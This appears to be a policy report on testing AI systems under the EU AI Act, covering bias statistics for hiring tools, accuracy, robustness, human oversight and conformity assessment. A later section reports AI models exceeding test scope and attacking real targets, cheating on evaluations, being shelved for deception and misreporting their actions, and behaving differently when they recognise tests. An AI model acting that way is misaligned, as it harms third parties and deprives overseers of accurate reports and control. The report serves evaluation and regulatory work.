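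*(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.70/0.30 + 0.75/0.25) ÷ [ln(0.833/0.8)]² ≈ 20,000*

Few employers will ever have 20,000 applicants from a minority group, but the test needs that many mainly because 0.83 is close to the threshold. A tool with a true ratio of 0.95 would need only about 1,000 applicants per group, so a demanding burden of proof would mostly affect tools that barely pass.

It would be sensible to allow three verdicts. A tool passes if the whole interval lies above the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the provider has to collect more evidence. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) supports this approach. The study ran the same models under different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic, and checked whether the gap between groups stayed within 0.05. Changing the settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts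 where the interval contained 0.05, and none of the 43 where it did not. The comparison was made after the fact, but it suggests that a pass near the threshold can depend on details irrelevant to fairness.

A provider can gather more evidence by pooling applicants from several employers, which a single employer cannot easily do. The provider should compare groups within each employer before combining the results. Otherwise, if group B mostly applies to employers that shortlist very few applicants, the pooled ratio will suggest bias against group B even though every employer treats the groups alike.

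Even pooled data may include too few people to test combinations such as race and sex. Suppose group B contains 40 women and the tool selects 10 of them. Compared with group A's 30%, the ratio is still 0.83, but the interval now runs from 0.48 to 1.44. One fewer selection would lower the ratio to 0.75, a fail, and one more would raise it to 0.92. In the smallest groups, a test may not detect bias even if the tool rejects everyone. If the tool normally selects 30% of applicants, it would reject all eight members of a group by chance almost 6% of the time, so that result would not be significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this kind of limit for groups of different sizes.

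Real data sets often include too few people from each group to reliably detect a gap in error rates. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, estimated that the chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05 between two groups was 9% with 500 people in each group, 73% with 8,000 and 88% with 12,000. None of the 78 subgroups in the study's own data reached 8,000. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. An audit should therefore list the groups that were too small to judge, because a reader who sees no reported problem may otherwise assume there was none.

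### What should follow a fail

An employer whose selection procedure fails the four-fifths rule can still defend it with a validation study, which might show that scores predict job performance or that the test contains a representative sample of the work. The employer must also look for alternatives, and if two procedures serve its purpose about equally well, it should use the one with less adverse impact.

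The US government now rejects much of this scheme. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, calls the guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results regardless of intent. It argues that employers respond by taking race into account to make their numbers look right. It cites the case of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court. The opinion also objects to the burden of validation, counting 34 essential items of documentation for one type of study.

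The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, and other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. A lawyer told SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, that the opinion is a significant shift in the federal position but does not change the statute, into which Congress wrote disparate-impact liability in 1991. The opinion expressly does not address age discrimination. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the law rightly judges any screening device, whether a paper exam or an algorithm, by whether it measures what the job requires.

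The worry about race-based decisions deserves an answer, since the easiest way to fix a bad ratio is to add people from the disadvantaged group to the shortlist. Testing before launch allows better fixes, because a software provider can change its criteria before anyone's job depends on them. New Haven acted after candidates had sat the exam and knew how they had done. Suppose a CV tool has a ratio of 0.74 for women, and the provider traces most of the difference to a penalty for career breaks. If removing the penalty raises the ratio to 0.88 and leaves the tool's predictions of job performance no worse, the provider should remove it. Every applicant will then face the same rule, whatever their sex.

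If a tool fails the test, a law could require the provider to find the cause, show that the criterion predicts performance, try alternatives and test again, in that order. If the provider can neither justify the difference nor reduce it, the tool should stay off the market.

### Getting data on protected traits

All of these measures require the tester to know which group each applicant belongs to, and many CVs do not show it. European data protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing special categories of data, including ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, without a specific justification. Sex and age are not special categories, so they are easier to test.

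Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026, supplies a justification for detecting and correcting bias. Its first paragraph covers providers of high-risk systems. The second covers employers and other deployers of those systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the possible bias is likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The second paragraph permits testing without requiring it. In either case the processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation has to meet six conditions:

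- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
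- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on sharing makes the test harder to run, because employers hold the applicants' data while the provider is responsible for the tool. An employer can instead run the calculation itself and send the provider only totals, such as 50 selected out of 200, provided that the groups are large enough that nobody can be identified. The deletion rule makes it harder to repeat a test later on the same people. A provider should keep the totals and the exact method, so that an authority can at least check the arithmetic after the underlying records have been deleted.

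An organisation that has not recorded people's traits can try to infer them from names or other details, but the errors vary greatly between groups. Keita and colleagues signalled a group in 504 CVs through names, memberships and languages, then checked whether four language models could recognise it. The models correctly identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions in at least 98.5% of answers, but Native American versions in only 48% and white versions in only 8%. The low figures arose mostly because the models answered that they could not tell. These CVs contained deliberate clues, so the high figures probably overstate how well inference would work on ordinary applications.

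Wrong guesses about which group people belong to tend to make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 0.67. If the groups are equal in size and the tester puts a random quarter of each into the wrong one, the measured rates become 27.5% and 22.5%. The ratio rises to 0.82, which turns a clear fail into a pass. A tester who relies on inferred traits should first measure how often the inferences are wrong, using people whose group is known, and then correct for the error.

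Synthetic CVs remove the need to guess an applicant's group, because their author decides which group each one represents. Article 4a also requires a provider to show that synthetic data would not be enough before it uses data on real people's traits. But selection rates for synthetic CVs may differ from those for real applicants. If the synthetic women have fewer career breaks than real women, the test will understate the effect of penalising breaks, and only real data can reveal the size of that error. Synthetic CVs are more reliable for checking whether a tool reacts to signs of group membership.

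### Paired tests for language models

To run such a check, the tester makes two copies of a CV that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the name, and gives both to the model with the same job advert. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from that sign. The tester doesn't need to know whether the candidates are qualified, because their qualifications are identical.

Gao and colleagues built their pairs around 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs. Most pairs tell a tester nothing about bias because the model accepts or rejects both candidates. The researchers therefore used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs with a split decision. If *b* pairs favour one group and *c* the other, the test statistic is:

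*(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)*

Paired tests can detect unequal treatment that the impact ratio would miss. GPT-3.5-turbo's split decisions went 953 to 443 in favour of distinctively White names, which gives a McNemar statistic of about 186, where anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Yet the model's gap of 2.12 percentage points would pass the four-fifths rule whenever it invites more than about 11% of the favoured group.

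Testers can also create as many candidates as they need, which makes it much easier to test combinations of traits such as race and sex. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. Using many names matters because any single name may also suggest an age or a social class.

The result can depend heavily on what the tester asks the model to do. Keita and colleagues turned each of 2,484 anonymised CVs into twelve versions, for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models processed every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. Each time, they estimated a salary, recommended ten jobs and wrote a short assessment. The full design called for 1,490,400 requests. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 0.98% to 2.82%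 higher for the male versions. The recommended jobs tilted slightly towards management for the male versions.

Gao and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in interview decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve later models they tested for gender, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. The two studies used different sets of models and different instructions, so they do not contradict each other. Together they are a good reason to test the output that the product will give to employers. A provider whose tool both ranks applicants and suggests salaries needs to test both outputs.

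The choice of what to change in the CV matters too, because changing the wording along with the candidate's gender can make an effect of wording look like an effect of gender. Keita and colleagues' male versions contained words such as "decisive", while the female versions had words such as "empathetic". In a separate run on 300 CVs, they varied the wording independently of the name, title and pronouns. With identical wording, male identity details raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where there was a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

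A test that changes only names may miss other signals. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a recruiting tool developed at Amazon that learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". A useful set of tests would change the name alone, then a membership alone, then both. It should also use the product's real instructions and full job adverts. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

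### The objection to relying on one number

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* also cites an argument by Raghavan and colleagues that hiring bias is a social, technical and legal problem at once, and that no single metric resolves it. The impact ratio leaves out people who never applied because the advert put them off or the job required an unnecessary degree. A provider could also easily manipulate the ratio by testing its tool at a lenient cut-off, where nearly everyone passes and the ratio moves towards 1. Paired tests have a loophole too, because a tool that deletes names before reading a CV will pass any test that changes only the name, even if it penalises career breaks.

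These criticisms are right about the limits of a single number, but letting providers choose the measure would make manipulation easier. Because the measures conflict, a provider could report calibration or the impact ratio, whichever makes its tool look better. A fixed measure at least lets outsiders compare tools and notice when one gets worse.

The law can make cheating harder by requiring both an impact ratio and a paired test, which have different weaknesses. Deleting names does not change the impact ratio if the penalty for career breaks remains, and a lenient cut-off does not hide score differences caused by a name if the paired test compares raw scores. Providers should also publish the numbers of applicants and selections in each group at every cut-off they tested, so that others can calculate the rejection rates and any measures the provider left out. Those figures will still omit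 people who were deterred from applying. To detect that gap, an authority would have to compare the applicants with the people in the area who could do the job. The employer would have to answer for its advert and entry requirements, which the software provider may never have seen.

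## Designing tests of accuracy, robustness and dangerous capabilities

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". As with bias, the Act gives no number, so each provider has to work out what "appropriate" means until a harmonised standard defines it. Article 9 requires providers to define, before testing, metrics and thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose. They must also state the system's level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

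### From "appropriate accuracy" to a pass mark

The intended use determines which errors matter most. Suppose a provider sells a CV tool for picking out applicants who meet the requirements in a job advert, and recruiters read only the applications it shortlists. The worst error is then to leave out a qualified applicant, because no person will see that application. If recruiters read every application and the tool only sets the order, ranking a qualified applicant too low does much less harm.

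The provider next needs a test set of applications for which it knows the right answer. Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done the job, but experienced recruiters can judge whether an application meets the advert's requirements. The provider could have three recruiters read 2,000 past applications, without seeing the tool's scores, and take the majority view. The applications should cover the jobs, countries and file formats for which it sells the tool, and the developers must not have used them to build it. If the three recruiters often disagree, the requirements are probably too vague to test against.

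Suppose 400 of the 2,000 applicants meet the requirements. Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, would be a poor metric, because a tool that rejected everyone would score 80%. A better metric is the miss rate, the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects. The provider should report it with the share of shortlisted applicants who are unqualified, since a tool can get a miss rate of zero by shortlisting everyone.

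The pass mark needs a justification other than the tool's own results, such as the performance of current practice. If recruiters working at their normal speed miss 12% of the applicants whom the panel accepts, a tool that misses more than that leaves applicants worse off. A hospital might reasonably require a sepsis alarm to outperform current practice, because a missed case can be fatal.

Say the tool misses 40 of the 400 qualified applicants, or 10%. The standard error is:

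*√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) = 0.015*

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 7% to 13%. It contains the 12% pass mark, so the result is inconclusive under the three-verdict rule suggested for fairness tests. With 1,600 qualified applicants and the same miss rate, the interval would run from 8.5% to 11.5% and the tool would pass.

COMPL-AI, a 2024 project, tried this kind of translation for language models across the whole Act. It turned the Act's obligations into 18 technical requirements and tested them with 27 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, object that a fixed set of language-model benchmarks cannot cover the variety of systems regulators will see. Their open-source software lets testers choose tests for each system from a catalogue and stores the results in a common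 format. They have used parts of it in one live sandbox, but not the part that tailors the tests.

Buscemi and colleagues argue that nobody can prescribe metrics and thresholds in advance. That is true of the Act as a whole, because no single metric suits both a lift-door camera and a hiring tool, but it is less convincing within one category. Most hiring tools do much the same job, so a standards body could choose the miss rate as their metric and specify how to measure it, even if the pass mark varied between occupations. Employers could then compare tools, as with fairness.

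### Robustness and the trouble with averages

In Article 15, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while the cybersecurity requirement covers deliberate manipulation. To test robustness, the provider takes applications that the tool has already scored and changes something that should not affect the decision, for example by scanning the document, adding typing mistakes, or putting education before work history. It then counts how often the shortlisting decision changes. It should also run unchanged applications several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. A test for manipulation would include applications with hidden instructions to the model.

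An average score can hide a lot of inconsistency. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family four times each and get all 16 answers right. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

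The arithmetic shows why the two figures differ. If a model answers a question correctly in *c* of its six tries, the chance that four of those tries, drawn at random, are all correct is:

*(number of ways to choose 4 from c) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)*

Suppose a model is tested on a family of four questions, with six tries at each. It always gets three of the questions right and gets the fourth right five times out of six, so 23 of its 24 answers are correct, an average of 96%. If four tries at each question are picked at random, the chance that all 16 answers are correct is only one in three, because 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries at the fourth question leave out the wrong answer.

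Errors also tend to fall on the same questions. If they were spread at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time, compared with the 85.8% that Kelly and colleagues found. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. If a hiring tool's errors were concentrated in this way, the same kinds of applicant would lose out at every employer that used it.

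The study does not show how often models fail at ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual volunteers or staff answering the original questions were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' score on single tries. No person answered the same question repeatedly, so the study has no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. A law that required perfect consistency would probably hold software to a standard that the people it replaces could not meet.

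An average can also hide poor performance on one group of inputs. Suppose 40 of the 400 qualified applicants in the earlier example sent scanned CVs. The tool finds 20 of them and 340 of the other 360. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, but it misses half of the people who sent scans. The provider should therefore break down the miss rate in the instructions by file format, language and type of job.

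### Benchmark validity

A test is valid if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined the property, chose tasks and scored answers, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. An earlier review, *BetterBench* (2024), assessed 24 benchmarks and found that most did not report statistical significance and were hard to replicate. A provider that picks a well-known "reasoning" or "safety" benchmark therefore can't assume that the score is very informative about its own product.

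Even careful authors write many faulty questions. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families of questions left after removing those that people found hard. An audit then removed 115 of them, nearly half, for faults such as ambiguous wording, a wrong reference answer or a variant that changed the task. Without the audit, some of the models' correct answers would have been marked wrong.

Publishing test questions causes a different problem, because developers may train their models on them. The researchers released 112 questions and kept the other 432 private. An authority running an official test could do the same, but a provider that failed could not then check whether the questions were fair. The authority could let an independent reviewer see the questions the system got wrong.

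### Testing human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding the output. It also identifies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, as a risk. A provider has to test the person and the system together to find out whether the person will press an override button at the right moment, because showing that the product has the button doesn't establish this.

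For the CV tool, the provider would recruit people who screen job applicants, give them the tool's real interface and a normal workload, and plant some errors, such as a strong applicant with a low score. It would count how many planted errors they correct and how many good decisions they overrule.

The errors recruiters correct and the errors they introduce both matter. The tool in the example misses 40 of 400 qualified applicants. If recruiters check the low-ranked applications and shortlist a quarter of those 40, the number missed falls to 30. But if they also wrongly remove 3% of the 360 qualified people already on the shortlist, they add 11 more. Together, the recruiters and the tool miss 41 people, one more than the tool alone.

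Dratsch and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned each one to a standard category based on how suspicious it looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

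The participants were trained specialists who knew they were in a study, so the result is a serious reason for caution about relying on a human reviewer as a safeguard. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. Errors may be rarer in real use, and people may pay less attention when they are, so real oversight could be even worse. A more realistic test takes much more work. If the provider plants errors in 5% of cases and wants each participant to see 30 of them, each participant has to review 600 cases.

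### Dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure the most that a model can do, and a high score is cause for concern. A hiring tool should be right every time, so testers measure how often it fails. An attacker who uses a model to break into a network can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, so testers give the model good tools and several attempts, and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

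The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before release. Its work covers cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In one type of cyber test, the model must retrieve a protected piece of data, known as a flag, from a simulated network. AISI ran this test on Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so that the result would reflect the model's underlying ability.

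A low score does not prove that a model is incapable, since the testers may not have drawn out everything it can do. A high score can also mislead, because models sometimes cheat. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating and treats the number of cases it finds as a minimum. Testers therefore need to check how a model reached its answer before they count the answer as a success.

The tests themselves can also be dangerous. AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access for cyber tests, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by October it had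 tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed their design, and that it resumed most of its work. A law that requires such tests should also set rules for containing them.

Developers mostly decide for themselves what level of capability is too dangerous and what to do when a model reaches it. OpenAI's policy has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra reached this level in September 2026, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the extra protections, including stricter isolation inside the company and monitoring of the model's tool use. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that the company delayed the release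 to run more safety tests and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

So a model can exceed a capability limit and still go on sale if its developer decides that the safeguards are good enough. Release then depends on the strength of the safeguards, which outsiders find harder to judge than a test score. Developers can also change the limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Such updates may be sensible as knowledge improves, but an outside body should at least approve any change a company makes shortly before releasing an affected model.

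### Unsafe behaviour and the GPT-6.1 Astra case

A model that can break into a computer may never do so unless someone asks. Behaviour tests measure what a model does when it could exceed its instructions or hide its actions. Testers give it a realistic task with limits, such as repairing one program without touching others, and count how often it oversteps them or misreports what it did. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

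OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it took.

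The case is good evidence that internal tests can stop a commercially important release, even weeks before launch, but weaker evidence that companies can be relied on to set their own standards for release. OpenAI wrote the tests, ran them and decided how to respond to the results, and a competitor with the same results could have gone ahead with its release.

OpenAI also seems to have judged the model at least partly against its predecessor. That is a practical way to catch a product getting worse, but it does not show that the predecessor was safe enough. It can also let standards slip if the developer tolerates small declines. For example, if a developer accepts any new model whose rate of overstepping is at most one percentage point higher than the last one's, the rate could rise from 2% to 7% over five releases. A fixed upper limit alongside the comparison would prevent this.

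### Models that recognise a test

Behaviour tests rely on the assumption that a model will act in much the same way after release, which is doubtful if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In its automated behaviour audits, Anthropic checks a model's internal activity for signs that the model treats the situation as a test and that this affects a choice it makes. It found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

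The value of a clean test result depends heavily on how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 10% of situations but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 100 test scenarios, its chance of passing them all is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If it recognises 43, only the other 57 can reveal misbehaviour, and the chance rises to about 1 in 400. If it recognises 90, the chance is about 1 in 3. Testers can make up for moderate recognition by adding scenarios, but once a model recognises nearly all of them, a clean result is very weak evidence of safety.

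This calculation treats recognised scenarios as a random selection. But the most serious scenarios may be the easiest to recognise, because testers have to invent them. The results would then be least reliable for those scenarios.

A failed test keeps most of its value as evidence even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the cyber test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Otherwise, a developer could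 explain away almost any failure.

A pass deserves more caution because, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges, the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Monitoring after release can catch some of what a test misses, usually by having one AI model review the actions and written reasoning of another. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this depends on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Regulators therefore can't simply accept weaker tests and count on monitoring to make up the difference.

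Testers can still make a pass more informative by building scenarios from real tasks, as OpenAI did with its programming work, and by reporting separately how the model behaved when it showed signs of recognising the test and when it did not. If the results differ, those from scenarios where the model showed no signs of recognition are the better guide to its behaviour after release. If the model shows signs of recognition in nearly every scenario, the verdict should be inconclusive, and the developer should have to find better evidence before a wide release. The same precautions apply to a CV tool built on a frontier model, because the model might recognise synthetic applications as a test for bias.

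## Carrying out the EU's conformity assessment

A provider needs more than good test results to sell a high-risk system in the EU. It must also show that the system meets every requirement in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, keep the evidence in a prescribed form, and complete a conformity assessment, either alone or with a notified body.

The European Parliament and Council postponed these duties when they amended the Act in July 2026. For systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring tools and biometric systems, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending regulation contains only the replacement passages, so Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, is easier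 to work from.

The exemption for older systems is generous. Under the new recitals, a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Private employers could buy an unassessed tool in 2029 and still be using it to screen applicants in 2030. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

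### Building the file

For the CV tool, the provider starts with a risk file under Article 9, listing the ways the tool could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must consider both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. It must also consider whether the tool could harm people under 18, which matters if employers will use it to choose apprentices.

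The Act then ranks the remedies. If the tool marks people down for career breaks, the provider must first try to remove that penalty through design. For risks it cannot remove, the provider adds controls, such as having a recruiter read the affected applications, and informs or trains the employer. The finished file records each risk, its remedy and the reasons for accepting any remaining risk, along with the metrics and thresholds for the tests.

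Article 10 requires the provider to explain where its data came from, who labelled it, what assumptions the provider made, which biases it looked for and what data is missing. Article 4a lets the provider use sensitive data to check for bias under strict conditions. The data must be representative enough for the intended purpose, including where employers will use the tool. A provider that has only Dutch applications for office jobs needs more data before it sells to Spanish hospitals. A provider that rents its language model has a harder problem because it cannot inspect the model's training text. It depends on what the supplier discloses under their written agreement, and its own test data becomes the main evidence.

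Before launch, the provider must bring this material together in the technical documentation required by Article 11. Annex IV prescribes its contents, which include the system's design, the changes the provider has planned, dated and signed test reports, and the plan for monitoring after launch. The provider keeps the documentation for ten years. Since the 2026 amendments, small mid-cap companies as well as smaller firms may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

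To meet Article 12, the provider builds automatic event logging into the system. The Act does not list the entries for a hiring tool, but a useful log would show the model version, the score, the employer's cut-off and whether a recruiter overruled the ranking. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Discrimination cases such as the Workday suit can last for years, so a provider should keep the logs longer where data protection law allows.

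Under Article 13, the provider uses the instructions for use to tell employers how accurate the tool is, when it is likely to go wrong, how to interpret a score and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. For Article 14, on human oversight, the provider designs the override functions and describes them in the instructions. The planted-error test with recruiters would provide evidence that these functions work.

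Article 15 adds the test reports on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The security tests should cover applications with hidden instructions and attempts to corrupt the training data. Some software also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. If the provider has shown that the tool meets those requirements, the amended Article 42 treats the tool as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

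Finally, Article 17 requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures that covers thirteen subjects, from design control to incident reporting. One procedure might name who can approve a new language model and which tests the model must pass first. A provider would do well to start with this article, even though it comes after the others, because the procedures determine how staff do the work that the earlier articles require.

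### Signing for the CV tool

Under Article 43, providers of hiring tools use the simplest procedure, internal control, which Annex VI sets out in three steps. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets Articles 8 to 15. Finally, it checks that the tool's design process and planned monitoring match the documentation.

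The Act does not require a report on these checks, but a careful provider would write one. It could list each requirement, with a reference to the evidence for it and the name of the person who judged that evidence sufficient. The provider could then show an inspector years later how it reached its conclusion, even if the staff involved have left.

Under Article 47, the provider signs a short EU declaration of conformity. In it, the provider identifies the tool, lists any standards it relied on and accepts sole responsibility. If the tool processes personal data, as a CV tool does, the provider also declares that the tool complies with data protection law. The provider then adds the CE marking under Article 48. For software, the marking can be digital, as long as users can easily find it through the interface or a machine-readable code.

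The last step before launch is to register the tool in the EU database under Article 49. The entry describes the tool's purpose, inputs and operating logic, and includes copies of the declaration and the instructions for use. A rejected applicant can therefore look up the accuracy the provider claims. The provider shares the risk file and test reports only if an authority asks for them, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

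### A face recognition system

Suppose another company sells a camera system that compares the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of people banned from matches, in a country whose law permits this. The company prepares the same kinds of documents, but some requirements are stricter. The log must show when each search took place, which database the system used, which input produced a match and who checked the result. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for some police and border uses.

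That second look matters because most alerts can be wrong even when the false match rate is low. Suppose 40,000 people attend a match and 20 of them are banned. A system that finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly matches one in every thousand other spectators will raise about 58 alerts, and only 18 of them, or 31%, will be correct. The provider could truthfully advertise a false match rate of 0.1%, but it should also tell the stadium in the instructions to expect about 40 false alerts.

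This provider has to go to a notified body until suitable harmonised standards, or "common specifications" written by the Commission, are available. Article 43 lets it choose internal control instead only if it has applied standards or specifications that cover the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The only standard the EU has cited for the Act so far deals with quality management, which is a separate duty under Article 17.

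The notified body first assesses the quality management system. It then examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data if needed. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. If it cannot determine any other way whether the system meets the requirements, it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters.

A system that passes receives a certificate, valid for up to four years. The provider can then sign the declaration, add the CE marking with the notified body's number, and register. If the notified body refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying. After launch, the notified body audits the company periodically and assesses any change that could affect compliance.

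If the customer is the police or an immigration or asylum authority, the public authority that supervises such systems on the market acts as the notified body, so the provider cannot choose its assessor.

### A medical device

Software that flags possible strokes on brain scans already needs assessment by a notified body under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, because doctors use its output in diagnosis. Article 43(3) of the AI Act adds the Act's requirements to that procedure instead of creating a second one. The manufacturer keeps one technical file and signs one declaration. It adds to the usual clinical evidence with, for example, an account of which hospitals and scanners supplied the training images and a test of how often radiologists correct the software's mistakes. It does not register the software in the AI database, which covers only Annex III uses.

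The Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote Article 43(3), adding some work and removing some. The 2024 text made the AI requirements part of the product assessment but didn't mention the quality management system. The notified body must now also assess that system and audit it after launch. The recitals call this a technical correction. Manufacturers may build the AI procedures into the quality system they already run. The extra work should be modest for a device maker used to such audits.

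The amendments also make it easier for existing notified bodies to qualify to assess AI systems. Where the product law already provides for a joint procedure, a body can submit one application and undergo one assessment for designation under both that law and the AI Act. A body that covers several kinds of product needs to apply only once under the AI Act. Its designation lists codes for what it may assess. To assess the stroke software, a body would need one code for medical devices and another for systems that process images.

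Bodies already designated under product law may assess AI in the meantime, if their earlier designation covered certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, the interim power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, although the article sets only the deadline for applying. If the recitals are right, the power ends about six months before the duties for medical devices begin, so it would help manufacturers who want an early assessment but not those who wait until the summer of 2028.

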